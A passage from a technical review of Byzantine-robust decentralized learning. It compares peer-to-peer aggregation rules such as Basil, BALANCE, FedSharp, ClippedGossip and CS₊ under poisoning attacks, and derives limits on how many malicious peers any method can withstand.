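A larger test had 100 honest peers, each linked to a random 2% or 5% of the others (about two or five honest neighbours), plus an equal number of attackers. No rule reached satisfactory accuracy at 2%. At 5%, Bristle and Krum did quite well and the others did not. Krum's success is surprising because it had failed or done poorly in most of the ten-peer tests with non-i.i.d. data, and Verbraeken and colleagues don't explain it. The result suggests that rankings from ten peers may not hold in larger networks.

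### Gaps in the Bristle tests

These experiments provide no evidence that Bristle's distance-based prioritizer improves accuracy. With ten peers, each peer receives nine models, well below the cap of 30, so all nine pass regardless of how the prioritizer sorts them.

The test with 100 peers could be an exception, because the description of the attackers is ambiguous. If each honest peer had as many malicious neighbours as honest ones, it received about ten models at most, and again all of them would pass the prioritizer. If all the attackers were linked to every honest peer, each honest peer received more than 100 models, and the prioritizer would have had to choose among them. Krum's good result makes the second reading unlikely, since Krum could hardly have picked out five honest models among 100 malicious ones.

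Verbraeken and colleagues also report no run with the prioritizer switched off or with a different mix of near and far models. Their only test that clearly exceeds the cap measures speed. The accuracy results are therefore evidence for the performance-based integrator combined with pre-trained layers. It is unknown how much accuracy a peer loses when it has to leave out most of the models it receives.

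The integrator also had favourable conditions. MNIST is an easy dataset, and handwritten letters are an unusually good pre-training match for its handwritten digits because both use the same kinds of pen strokes. The peers had to train only a final layer on features that already suited the task. Verbraeken and colleagues tested no other pair of datasets, and a developer working with medical scans or sensor readings may not find a pre-training dataset that fits as well. Splitting MNIST by digit also guarantees that samples within each class follow the same distribution at every peer, as Bristle assumes.

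Two of the four attacks are generic and the other two target Krum and the trimmed mean, so none was designed against Bristle. In all the variations, Verbraeken and colleagues used label flipping, which the integrator can easily detect. They did not test an attack that corrupts only foreign digits, such as the earlier one that swaps sevens and eights.

### Basil with one class per peer

Elkordy and colleagues compared Basil with UBAR on CIFAR-10, using 100 peers, 33 of them malicious. With i.i.d. data, Basil's worst honest peer was about 16 percentage points more accurate than UBAR's.

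Much of this lead probably came from the ring rather than the filter. In a ring, each peer continues training the model that the previous peer has improved, so the model can go through dozens of training steps in one round. In UBAR's network, all peers train at the same time and then combine their results. Basil learned much faster than UBAR even without attackers. A ring with no defence learned faster still, because Basil's loss test sometimes picks an older model and so loses a few training steps. Basil's filter was clearly necessary, since the undefended ring did very badly under attack, but the 16-point lead doesn't show that this filter is better than UBAR's.

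When each peer held images from only one class, both UBAR and Basil failed under attack. Even without attackers, UBAR failed and Basil's accuracy was low. Once every peer had shared 5% of its images, Basil reached about 50% accuracy after 500 rounds. UBAR remained far behind with the same amount of sharing.

Basil gave reasonable results even when each peer shared only 0.5% of its 500 images. That is two or three images per peer, or about 250 in the whole network and 25 per class. A loss test apparently needs only a few samples of each class to be useful. However, the attackers in this experiment corrupted only their models, not the images they shared.

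Elkordy and colleagues also varied how many earlier models each peer stores. Basil worked well with ten but failed in every trial with two, because some honest peers had only malicious models to choose from. Storing more than necessary slowed learning, since peers using the loss test then had more old models to pick by mistake.

### BALANCE and a second test of UBAR

Fang, Zhang and colleagues tested BALANCE in 2024 against eight other rules, including UBAR. In the standard setup, four of 20 peers were malicious and every peer had ten neighbours. About 80% of a peer's MNIST images showed the same digit. In a more extreme version, each peer had images of only three digits. Rules that need to know the share of malicious neighbours were given the correct value.

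The table gives the error of the worst honest peer in per cent, where random guessing scores about 90. The ranges cover seven attacks.

| Rule | Mostly one digit, no attack | Mostly one digit, attacks | Three digits, no attack | Three digits, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 10–91 | 10 | 18–91 |
| Krum | 10 | 10–90 | 46 | 46–91 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 11–87 | 17 | 24–83 |
| Median | 14 | 14–66 | 56 | 56–89 |
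| UBAR | 14 | 14–90 | 42 | 42–91 |
| BALANCE | 10 | 10–11 | 10 | 11–14 |

In the standard setup, peers that trained alone had errors of up to 29%. Every rule in the table except BALANCE left at least one peer with an error above 29% under the attack that hurt that rule most.

UBAR's range is misleading because a single attack accounts for the high end. In this attack, malicious peers corrupt the features of their training data instead of the labels. It raised UBAR's error to 90%, even when only 10% of the peers were malicious. Under the other six attacks, UBAR's error was 14% or 15%, close to its error without attackers. Guo and colleagues had not tried the feature attack, and their finding that UBAR withstood every attack depended on which attacks they chose.

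The three-digit test also qualifies Verbraeken and colleagues' finding that MOZI gets stuck at local accuracy. A peer with three digits could label only about 30% of the test images correctly if it trained alone. With no attackers, UBAR's worst peer labelled 58% correctly, so it had learned a good deal from others, though far less than with plain averaging. One likely reason UBAR got past local accuracy is that it was given the true share of honest neighbours and could shortlist all of them, whereas MOZI was run in the Bristle tests on the assumption that only half were honest. UBAR's peers also trained for 2,000 rounds, compared with 300 in the Bristle tests. The two studies don't establish which difference mattered.

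BALANCE did well in every column. In the adaptive attack, one of the seven, the attackers knew the rule and all honest models, and added small changes to honest models to get past the filter. Under this attack, BALANCE's error was 11% in the standard setup and 14% with three digits. Fang, Zhang and colleagues report that it withstood the attack even when 80% of the peers were malicious. In a separate test, attackers tried to drive honest peers apart, much as the malicious B did in the line of three peers. BALANCE's error stayed at 10%, while UBAR's rose from 14% to 23% and the median's from 14% to 87%.

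BALANCE also did well when peers sometimes lost their connection. When peers had a 20% chance of dropping out of each round, BALANCE's error never exceeded 12%, while UBAR's reached 90% under three of the seven attacks.

The most realistic test used motion data from the smartphones of 30 people, with each person as one peer. People move differently, so data from the same activity probably differ between peers, a kind of difference that splitting MNIST by digit doesn't create. BALANCE's error was 4% or 5% under every attack, about the same as plain averaging without attackers. UBAR's was between 6% and 12%. Krum's was 10% under every attack, although it did badly with three digits per peer. The differences between people were apparently mild compared with missing some classes entirely, and the model was a simple logistic regression. The results are encouraging for everyday differences between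 users but provide little evidence about extreme ones.

The same team designed BALANCE and the adaptive attack used to test it. This attack is a much better test than those in the Bristle experiments, but an independent attacker might find a stronger one. For example, BALANCE accepts any model within its radius, so attackers could send models at the edge of the radius and push in the same direction every round. The published tests do not show how fully the adaptive attack exploited this.

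### FedSharp and Basil on noisy links

In 2026, Sinha and colleagues tested FedSharp against Basil in a ring of 100 peers, 33 of them malicious. Every link added a little random noise to every parameter. The attackers sent random parameters or used the hidden attack, and the data were either i.i.d. or moderately non-i.i.d. (Dirichlet sampling with α = 0.5). Across these four combinations, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST, and Basil reached 29.4% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached 32.8% to 48.8%, and Basil reached 10.0% to 30.5%.

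Most of the damage to Basil came from noise rather than from attackers. Sinha and colleagues ran Basil twice more, once with noise but no attackers and once with attackers but no noise. With noise alone, Basil deteriorated in much the same way as it did when attackers sent random parameters, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

On MNIST, Basil did well against attackers when there was no noise. FedSharp, tested with both attackers and noise, came within 1.3 points of Basil's noise-free accuracy or exceeded it. When attackers sent random parameters and the data were i.i.d., FedSharp reached 94.8%, so Basil without noise must have reached about 95%. With noise, Basil reached only 29.4%, a drop of about 65 points, even though its loss test rejected all the malicious models.

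On CIFAR-10, Basil was more accurate under the hidden attack than when attackers sent random parameters. The hidden attackers' models contained less noise than the honest peers' models, so the attack partly offset the damage from the links.

These results don't contradict Basil's earlier ones, which apply when models arrive unchanged. The noise in this test represents errors that remain after analogue radio transmission. Ordinary internet connections detect and correct errors, so peers that exchange models over them would not have this problem, and FedSharp's advantage over Basil would be much smaller.

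It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from better filtering. A FedSharp peer stored 66 models and averaged 33, while a Basil peer stored ten and chose one. Over the 500 rounds, each FedSharp peer also took 2,500 local training steps (five per turn), while each Basil peer took 500 (one per turn). Sinha and colleagues did not report runs that add these features one at a time. The clearest sign that the filter itself helps is that FedSharp, despite the noise, beat noise-free Basil under the hidden attack on MNIST. FedSharp's peak screening was designed for this attack.

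FedSharp's lead was small on harder data. With non-i.i.d. data from CIFAR-10 and the hidden attack, it reached 33.0% accuracy, compared with 31.6% for Basil when Basil's peers shared 5% of their images. Each figure comes from a single run, and Sinha and colleagues say the difference is not enough to establish an improvement. However, FedSharp did not require peers to share images. When attackers sent random parameters instead, FedSharp was less accurate on non-i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data than Basil without noise, possibly because FedSharp averages dissimilar models and discourages peers from adapting to their own data.

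### Why accuracies from different papers can't be ranked

In Ghavamipour and colleagues' test, plain averaging reached 60.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while two of ten peers flipped their labels. FedSharp's best result on the same dataset is 48.8%. Ghavamipour and colleagues used a larger neural network, fewer peers with more data each, a milder attack and noise-free links, so the gap does not show that plain averaging is the better defence.

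Seemingly minor details, such as how a peer uses its own model, can also change the result. Fang, Zhang and colleagues normally had each peer give its own model half the weight and apply the aggregation rule only to its neighbours' models. When they instead applied the rule to all the models together, including the peer's own, the error on MNIST without attackers rose from 14% to 25% for UBAR and from 10% to 18% for Krum. For BALANCE, lowering the weight a peer gave its own model from 0.9 to 0.1 reduced the error from 10% to 5% when attackers sent random noise. This five-point difference is larger than the gap between many of the rules in the published tables.

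Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. Label flipping prevented plain averaging from converging when Verbraeken and colleagues made half the peers malicious. When Fang, Zhang and colleagues made a fifth of the peers malicious and gave each peer mostly examples of one digit, the attack had no measurable effect, and the error of plain averaging stayed at 10%.

Papers also summarize accuracy in different ways. Verbraeken and colleagues report the average over peers, while the tests of UBAR, BALANCE and Basil mostly use the accuracy of the worst honest peer. An average can hide one peer's failure. If 15 of 16 honest peers have an error of 5% and the last one has an error of 90%, the average error is only about 10%. Filters that isolate peers with unusual data are likely to produce this pattern.

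Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, but the studies have too few filters in common to compare them all this way. Fang, Zhang and colleagues compared BALANCE with eight other rules, but not with Bristle or Basil, and Sinha and colleagues compared FedSharp only with versions of Basil. Their results therefore can't show whether Bristle would do better or worse than BALANCE or FedSharp under the same conditions.

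## Can a peer limit the pull of distant models instead of rejecting them?

A peer that rejects an honest model loses everything that model could have taught it. Clipping avoids the choice between accepting and rejecting. The peer takes the difference z between a received model and its own. If z is longer than a radius τ, the peer shortens it to length τ and keeps its direction:

Clip(z, τ) = z × min(1, τ/‖z‖)

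With two parameters and a radius of 1, a difference of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. He and colleagues put clipped differences into ordinary gossip averaging and called the result ClippedGossip:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)

With an infinite radius this is plain gossip, and with a radius of zero the peer trains alone.

This example again uses the five fully linked peers, with honest models at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 5. Every link has weight 1/5, and every peer uses a radius of 1. The table shows the honest models after one round.

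| Attacker sends | Peer at 0 | Peer at 0.2 | Peer at 0.4 | Peer at 5 | Honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 4.20 | 1.47 |
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 4.60 | 1.60 |
| −300 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 4.20 | 1.20 |

The honest mean was 1.4 before the round. Whatever the attacker sends, it can move that mean by at most 0.2, which is its weight times the radius. BRIDGE moved the mean to 0.85 in the same situation because it discarded the model at 5. Here that model still pulls the other honest models up, and they pull it down by the same amount, so these pulls cancel in the mean. This cancellation requires both peers on each link to use the same radius.

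Clipping also slows honest peers down. Without an attacker, the peer at 5 would move 0.6 towards the others, compared with 2.88 under plain gossip with the same weights. The limit on the attacker applies to each round separately, so its effect can add up. If the radius stayed at 1 and the peers only averaged, an attacker pushing the same way for 100 rounds could shift the mean by 20. The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest peers come to agree.

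### What one round guarantees

He and colleagues prove a bound for one round of averaging with a suitable radius. Let D² be the honest peers' mean squared distance from their average before the round. Afterwards, their mean squared distance from that same point is at most

(1 − γ + c√δ_max)² D²

In He and colleagues' version, γ is the spectral gap of the honest network, δ_max is the largest Byzantine weight around any honest peer, and c is a constant. Without attackers, the factor is (1 − γ)², the same as for plain gossip. With attackers, the bound guarantees progress only if γ is larger than c√δ_max. The honest average can move by up to c√δ_max × D, so attackers can't move the honest peers if they already agree.

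The square root makes the condition strict when γ is small. In the dumbbell network with γ = 0.0154, δ_max would have to be below 0.00024 even if c were only 1.

### ClippedGossip under attack

He et al. tested ClippedGossip on MNIST with non-i.i.d. data in two sparse networks. One was a small-world network, a ring of ten honest peers with some links randomly redirected (γ = 0.084). The other was a torus, a grid of nine honest peers whose edges wrap around (γ = 0.131). In each network, they linked two attackers to randomly chosen honest peers. The attackers used label flipping, bit flipping, "A Little Is Enough" or inner product manipulation, in which they send updates that point opposite to the average honest update.

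ClippedGossip did best in both networks under all four attacks. The geometric median came second and also did very well, although it had failed on the dumbbell without any attackers. The rules generally did better on the torus, which is better connected. He et al. show these results as curves from single runs, so the size of ClippedGossip's lead is hard to judge.

The one-round guarantee probably doesn't explain this success. Under the Metropolis rule, an attacker linked to a torus peer has a weight of at least about 1/6, whose square root is 0.41. With γ = 0.131, the guarantee would apply only if c were below about 0.32. Clipping can evidently work well under conditions its safety proof doesn't cover, at least against these attacks.

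In another test, five honest peers with i.i.d. data formed a ring, and each had two attackers among its neighbours. Each peer therefore had three honest models, including its own, and two from attackers. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attacks. When He and colleagues added an eleventh attacker, which left one peer without an honest majority, both rules failed every time, but ClippedGossip still worked. A peer using ClippedGossip doesn't need a majority to find a safe reference point because it starts from its own model, which it can trust.

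### A radius that peers can't compute

The proof uses a particular radius for each peer. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, write it as

τᵢ = √( (1/δᵢ) Σ Wᵢⱼ E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ), summed over the honest neighbours j,

where E denotes the expected value. They object that a peer can't compute this without knowing which neighbours are honest, which is exactly what it doesn't know. It would also have to know how noisy its neighbours' updates are.

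In the five-peer example, the radius depends heavily on this knowledge. For the peer at 0, all weights and δᵢ are 1/5 and cancel, so the correct radius is √(0.2² + 0.4² + 5²) = 5.02. If the attacker sends 1 and the peer guesses that its three nearest neighbours are the honest ones, it includes the attacker instead of the peer at 5 and gets √(0.2² + 0.4² + 1²) = 1.10. This smaller radius limits the attacker more tightly but also slows the honest peers, and the proof no longer applies.

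He and colleagues used a fixed radius of 1 in their standard MNIST tests. They also propose an adaptive radius, which a peer computes from its nearest neighbours after leaving out a share δ_max of the weight. On a dumbbell network with an attacker in each group, fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 gave similar accuracy, and they conclude that performance is not very sensitive to the radius. Gaucher and colleagues, however, call the radius a very sensitive parameter and say it is unclear what happens when it is too large.

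*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) supports the concern. In its experiments on non-i.i.d. MNIST data, ClippedGossip with a fixed radius of 0.3 and plain averaging both reached 48.99% accuracy when attackers reversed the sign of the average honest model. The radius was apparently too large for clipping to make a difference.

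Gaucher and colleagues also considered using one clipping radius for the whole network, which would preserve the honest mean when there are no attackers. Peers would have to coordinate to set it, and their models might never agree. Suppose one honest peer is at 1, all the others are at 0, and the attackers send 0. For safety, the network must clip at least as many differences as the attackers have links. If the attackers have more links than the peer at 1 has honest neighbours, the radius falls to zero and that peer stays at 1 forever. Separate radii for each peer avoid this problem, but the honest peers' pulls on each other no longer cancel exactly, so the mean can drift even without an attacker.

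### Adding up differences

In their later paper, Gaucher and colleagues place clipping in a general method called robust gossip. A peer computes the difference between its own model and each neighbour's, combines the differences with a robust rule F, and takes a step of size s:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − s F(differences xᵢ − xⱼ with weights wᵢⱼ)

If F is the weighted sum, this is plain gossip. A robust F should come close to the weighted sum over honest neighbours only.

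Alternatively, each peer can take a robust average of the models themselves, as BRIDGE does. In a sparse network, this can give the wrong result even if the rule removes every malicious model. Each peer then averages over its own neighbourhood, so well-connected peers count for more. This is why the line A–B–C settled at 3.86 instead of 4 under plain averages. Using differences avoids this bias because each link has the same weight in both directions.

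Wu and colleagues measured the effect in a network where honest peers had different numbers of neighbours. Without attackers, accuracy was 89.26% with a version of clipping that averaged each neighbourhood equally and 90.19% with ClippedGossip, which uses symmetric weights. The bias lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point here, but it would matter more if the best-connected peers had very unusual data.

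Robust averages can also keep honest groups apart, as on the dumbbell, even when several links join the groups. Wu and colleagues describe six honest peers in two groups of three, where each peer is linked to both others in its group and to two peers in the other group. Suppose one group is at 0 and the other at 6. Counting its own model, each peer has three values from its own group and two from the other, so the median equals its current value and neither group ever moves.

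Adding up the differences brings the peers closer together, while taking their median wouldn't, because it would be zero. A peer at 0 has two differences of length 6, so with a step size of 1/6 it moves to 2, and the peers at 6 move to 4. The gap shrinks by two thirds and the mean stays at 3.

### How Gaucher and colleagues measure robustness

Let zⱼ be the difference from neighbour j, and let b be an upper limit on the Byzantine weight around a peer. Gaucher and colleagues call F a (b, ρ)-robust summation if, whatever the attackers send,

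‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ b Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²

Both sums run over the honest neighbours only. The left side is the squared error that attackers and the defence together cause. The right side grows with the Byzantine weight and with the honest neighbours' distances from the peer. The constant ρ, unrelated to the ρ in UBAR, measures the quality of the rule. Halving it doubles the maximum Byzantine weight for which the method's guarantee holds.

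If all honest neighbours agree with the peer, the right side is zero, so F must be zero too. Clipping with a fixed positive radius fails this condition because an attacker could still pull the peer away, so the radius has to depend on the differences the peer receives.

Gaucher and colleagues compare three rules. They are simplest when every link has weight 1, so that b is a number of neighbours.

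- Trimming drops the b longest differences and adds up the rest. It has ρ = 4.
- CS₊, their practical clipping rule, sets the radius to the length of the 2b-th longest difference. It has ρ = 2.
- Clipping with perfect knowledge sets the radius to the length of the b-th longest honest difference. It has ρ = 1, but peers can't use it because they don't know which differences are honest.

The factor of two in CS₊ protects the radius from attackers. At most b of the 2b longest differences are malicious, so at least b honest ones are at least as long as the radius. The attackers' combined pull therefore never exceeds that of the b most distant honest neighbours.

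The table applies the rules to the peer at 0, with b = 1 and a step size of 1/4. Without the attacker, the peer would move to 1.4, the honest mean. The last column gives the largest error that each rule's ρ allows.

| Rule | Attacker at 1 | Attacker at 300 | Attacker at −4.9 | Largest allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 0.40 | 1.40 | −1.08 | 2.51 |
| CS₊ | 0.65 | 2.65 | 0.15 | 1.77 |
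| Clipping with perfect knowledge | 1.65 | 2.65 | 0.18 | 1.25 |

Trimming works perfectly against the crude attack at 300 because it removes only the malicious difference. An attacker at −4.9 is slightly closer than the honest peer at 5, so trimming drops the honest model and keeps the malicious one. The peer loses an upward pull of 5 and gains a downward pull of 4.9, which brings the error close to the maximum that ρ = 4 allows. CS₊ shortens the honest pull from 5 to 4.9, so the honest and malicious pulls cancel. CS₊ does worse than trimming against the crude attack, but its worst case is much better.

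Experiments with crude attacks therefore make trimming look more robust than it is. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a trimming rule facing a badly designed attack behaves as if there were no attackers. In their own tests, they searched for the attack strength that caused the largest error at each honest peer.

On MNIST, with 26 honest peers in two groups, CS₊ was highly resilient. ClippedGossip, trimming and IOS did worse, particularly against an attack that exploits the network's structure. Each result comes from a single run, and the data were only moderately non-i.i.d. (Dirichlet sampling with α = 1).

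CS₊ can still restrict useful information. At the bridge of the dumbbell with b = 1, trimming and UBAR usually drop the other group's model. CS₊ keeps it but shortens its difference from the peer's own model to the length of the second-longest difference, which comes from a neighbor in the peer's own group. Some information crosses the bridge, but only slowly if the peers within the group already agree closely.

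The method also works when some messages are late. If peers waited for every message, attackers could stop training by sending nothing. A peer can instead proceed once the missing messages have a combined weight of at most b. Gaucher and colleagues show that this at most doubles ρ, so for CS₊ it would rise from 2 to at most 4. Peers normally need some information about the whole network to choose a step size. With Metropolis weights, they can use a step size of 1/2 and need to know only how many neighbours they and their neighbours have.

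### Two earlier methods as special cases

In nearest-neighbour averaging, a rule by Farhadkhani and colleagues, a peer drops the f models farthest from its own and averages the remaining n − f, including its own. This is the same as trimming when all peers are linked to one another with equal weights. For the peer at 0 with the attacker at 1, the average is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.4, as in the table. The rule is also the same as UBAR's distance stage without the loss test. Trimming extends it to sparse networks, where Gaucher and colleagues' guarantee still applies.

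ClippedGossip is the clipped sum with the radius from He and colleagues' proof. Computing that radius requires knowing which neighbours are honest, yet Gaucher and colleagues prove only ρ = 4 for it, the same as for trimming. The radius can also be larger than necessary. Suppose a peer has nine honest neighbours, each at distance 1, and one attacker, all with equal weights. The radius is then √9 = 3, so the attacker can pull the peer three times as hard as any honest neighbour can. Clipping with perfect knowledge would set the radius to 1, and so would CS₊ if the attacker sent a distant model.

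### Discarding outliers step by step

Wu and colleagues' own rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), rejects models but keeps the symmetric weights. A peer computes the weighted average of all the models it has, including its own, and discards the model farthest from that average, though never its own. It repeats this with the remaining models until it has discarded q models, then takes the average of the rest as its new model.

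The peer must choose a q at least as large as its number of Byzantine neighbours. The guarantee also requires that the q neighbours with the most weight together hold less than a third of the total weight. Wu and colleagues consider q easier to estimate than a clipping radius, whose best value depends on the task.

The rules were compared in a network of ten honest peers and two attackers. Each honest peer had images of only one digit, and ClippedGossip used the fixed radius of 0.3. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

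| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | ClippedGossip | IOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.73 | 91.72 | 91.73 | 91.73 |
| Random noise | 15.79 | 90.08 | 91.55 | 91.68 |
| Reversed sign | 48.99 | 72.02 | 48.99 | 91.66 |
| Isolation | 10.00 | 58.53 | 86.12 | 91.64 |
| Copying an honest model | 91.66 | 87.21 | 91.65 | 88.84 |
| A Little Is Enough | 91.11 | 77.85 | 91.11 | 82.78 |

In the isolation attack, the malicious models cancel everything a plain average would learn from honest neighbours. IOS was far better than ClippedGossip against reversed signs and somewhat better against isolation, but ClippedGossip did better when attackers copied honest models or kept their models within the spread of honest ones. IOS probably discarded honest peers in those cases. Each peer held only one digit, so each such mistake removes a source of information about that digit. Plain averaging also did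 well under these two attacks, so ClippedGossip's lead seems to come from keeping honest models rather than from limiting malicious ones.

### Removing some models and clipping the rest

Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, replace ClippedGossip's radius with one that peers can compute. A peer first removes the models farthest from its own, up to a total weight of δ_max, and gives their weight to its own model. It then clips the others with the radius

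τᵢ = √( (1/δ_max) Σ Wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ), summed over the neighbours that remain.

This is nearly the formula that Gaucher and colleagues object to, but it uses the remaining neighbours instead of the honest ones. The change weakens the guarantee, because the bound on ClippedGossip's error depends on the weighted average of the squared distances to honest neighbours, while the new bound depends on the largest of those distances. A single distant honest neighbour can therefore make the new bound much looser. The removal step also brings back the risk of rejecting honest models. For example, when the attacker is at 1, the peer at 0 removes the honest model at 5.

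Yang and Ghaderi tested the method on MNIST, which they sorted by digit and divided among 30 peers. With a neural network and five Byzantine peers, the method was 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than ClippedGossip, depending on the attack. With ten Byzantine peers, the lead was 4 points under "A Little Is Enough", 26 under inner product manipulation and 35 under an attack that drives honest peers' models apart. Yang and Ghaderi don't state which radius they used for ClippedGossip, so part of the lead could come from a poorly chosen radius.

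Peers need an upper bound on δ_max. If they have none, Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a low value and raising it whenever training fails or accuracy is too low. That could be difficult for a peer that holds data from only a few classes, because it can't measure accuracy on the others.

### What a peer has to know in advance

| Method | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, as proved | Which neighbours are honest |
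| ClippedGossip, fixed radius | A radius that suits the task |
| Trimming and CS₊ | An upper limit b on the Byzantine weight |
| IOS | An upper limit q on the number of Byzantine neighbours |
| Remove-then-clip | An upper limit on δ_max |

Assuming too few attackers can remove the protection entirely. Suppose the peer at 0 has its three honest neighbours and two attackers that both send 300, but it assumes only one attacker. The second-longest difference is 300, so CS₊ sets its radius to 300 and shortens nothing. Trimming, IOS and remove-then-clip each discard one malicious model and keep the other at full length. ClippedGossip with a fixed radius of 1 still limits each attacker's pull to 1 times that attacker's weight, although it lacks a convergence guarantee.

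Setting the limit b too high wastes information from honest neighbours. With b = 2, a CS₊ peer with three neighbours would have to clip four differences but has only three. In such cases, Gaucher and colleagues' 2024 version sets the radius to zero, so the peer ignores all its neighbours, even if every one is honest.

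## How many malicious peers can any method withstand?

The guarantees for CS₊, trimming and IOS hold only while the number of attackers stays below some limit. A better rule can raise that limit, but only up to a point. Beyond it, attackers can make honest peers receive the same messages in two situations that require different answers, so no rule can be right in both.

### One attacker that imitates a whole group

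He et al. prove this for a dumbbell network, in which a single link joins two groups. To keep the argument simple, every peer holds 0 or 1 instead of a model, and the honest peers try to compute the average of their values. All peers in group A hold 0. Group A has one link to an equally large honest group B and another to a Byzantine peer, which is also linked to B.

1. In World 1, all peers in B hold 0, so the honest average is 0. The Byzantine peer pretends to belong to another group that is built just like B but holds only ones. It works out what the members of this imaginary group would do in each round and sends the resulting messages.
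2. In World 2, all peers in B hold 1, so the honest average is 0.5. The Byzantine peer now imitates a group that holds only zeros.
3. In both worlds, A has one link to a group of zeros and one link to a group of ones. Its peers receive the same messages, so whatever procedure they follow, they arrive at the same answer v.
4. That answer is off by |v| in World 1 and by |v − 0.5| in World 2. The two errors add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25.

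More rounds don't help, because the attacker can continue the imitation for as long as the peers exchange messages. Larger groups don't help either. The attacker controls 2 of 93 links with ten peers in each group and 2 of about a million with a thousand in each, but in both cases the error is at least 0.25 in one of the worlds.

The proof assumes that honest peers hold different values. If A's peers knew that all honest peers had similar data, they could rule out World 2 and trust the zeros. The proof also assumes that A's peers cannot check which peers exist. A list of all genuine peers and signed messages would together expose the imaginary group, but He and colleagues consider such a list unrealistic in a sparse network.

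The attacker does so much damage because only one honest link connects A and B. He and colleagues argue that the ratio δ_max/γ² measures this difficulty, where δ_max is the largest Byzantine weight around any honest peer and γ is the spectral gap. When they had peers average numbers under attack, ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to this ratio, and neither δ_max nor γ alone predicted it. The median and the trimmed mean had large errors even with little Byzantine weight and a well-connected network.

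"Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip" gives γ = 0.35 and a Byzantine share of 10% as an example of safe conditions for its method. Its one-round guarantee requires γ to exceed c√δ_max. With δ_max = 0.1, √δ_max is about 0.32, so the example works only if the constant c is at most about 1.1. But Gaucher and colleagues describe this constant as large.

### The limit set by connectivity

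Gaucher and colleagues give a more exact limit. It uses their criterion of r-robustness, which requires communication to bring honest peers closer to their original average. The idea behind their proof already works with three peers, all linked to one another, one of them malicious.

Suppose A holds 0 and receives a 0 from one neighbour and a 1 from the other. If the neighbour that sent the 1 is the attacker, the honest peers all hold 0, and r-robustness requires them to stay there because their distance from the average is zero and must remain zero. A can't tell which neighbour is malicious, so it must keep its 0 whenever it receives these two messages.

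The attacker, C, can exploit this. Suppose A holds 0 and B holds 1, and C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. Each honest peer now has one neighbour that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so each keeps its number, and the two numbers never get closer. A could tell B what C sent, but B couldn't know whether A or C was lying.

The general proof replaces each of the three peers with a fully linked group of m peers and links each peer to k peers in each of the other two groups. One whole group is Byzantine, so every honest peer has k Byzantine neighbours. With unit weights, b = k and the algebraic connectivity μ₂ of the honest network is 2k. By the same argument as before, the two honest groups can't approach each other, so no guarantee based only on μ₂ and b can hold once 2b reaches μ₂.

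The attack works even when honest neighbours far outnumber malicious ones. With m = 100 and k = 2, every honest peer has 101 honest neighbours and only two malicious ones, but most of the honest neighbours belong to the peer's own group and have no information about the other group that the peer lacks.

In a fully linked network with unit weights, μ₂ is the number of honest peers and b is the number of attackers. The condition 2b < μ₂ therefore requires more than twice as many honest peers as attackers, so attackers must make up less than a third of the network. With a trusted server, the usual limit is a half. The server receives one message from each participant, whereas without a server, C could send different numbers to A and B.

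The guarantees for actual rules require a stricter condition, 2ρb < μ₂, where ρ is the rule's quality constant. This means 4b < μ₂ for CS₊ and 8b < μ₂ for trimming. The table applies these conditions to two fully linked groups of six honest peers, with increasing numbers of links between the groups. The dumbbell has one such link, and when there are more, they are spread evenly over the peers. Each entry is the largest number of attackers allowed among an honest peer's neighbours.

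| Links between the groups | μ₂ | Limit for any method | CS₊ | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dumbbell) | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 36 (fully linked) | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

When all twelve honest peers are linked to one another, no method can have a guarantee of this kind against more than five attackers. CS₊ has a guarantee against two, and trimming against one. As a fully linked network grows, the limits approach a third of all peers for any method, a fifth for CS₊ and a ninth for trimming.

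No method can have such a guarantee on the dumbbell, even against one attacker, because 2b would be 2 and μ₂ is only 0.26. Scaling all the link weights equally doesn't help, since it changes b and μ₂ by the same factor. The groups need at least 7 links between them before any method can have a guarantee against one attacker, and at least 13 before CS₊ has one.

Clipping with perfect knowledge of which neighbours are honest has ρ = 1 and would reach the limit for any method. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a rule that peers can use in practice could also reach it. They calculate that earlier guarantees are much weaker. The condition for IOS is 8b√|H| ≤ μ₂, where |H| is the number of honest peers, so a fully linked network would need 64 honest peers for a guarantee against one attacker. With 64 honest peers, CS₊ has a guarantee against 15 attackers.

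### Agreement on the wrong value

The honest average can shift even when these conditions hold. For the twelve fully linked peers with two attackers, one round of CS₊ reduces the mean squared distance from the original average to at most two thirds of its earlier value. Without attackers, one round of gossip would reduce it to zero.

If the peers repeat the step, they eventually agree, but the attackers can shift their average a little in every round. Gaucher and colleagues bound the total shift. In this example it is at most about 4.4 times the peers' original root-mean-square distance from their average, or about 1.4 times with a single attacker. These are worst-case bounds, and a real attack may shift the average much less. But under these bounds, the peers could still agree on a number that is further from the correct value than their own numbers were at the start.

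### Networks beyond the limit

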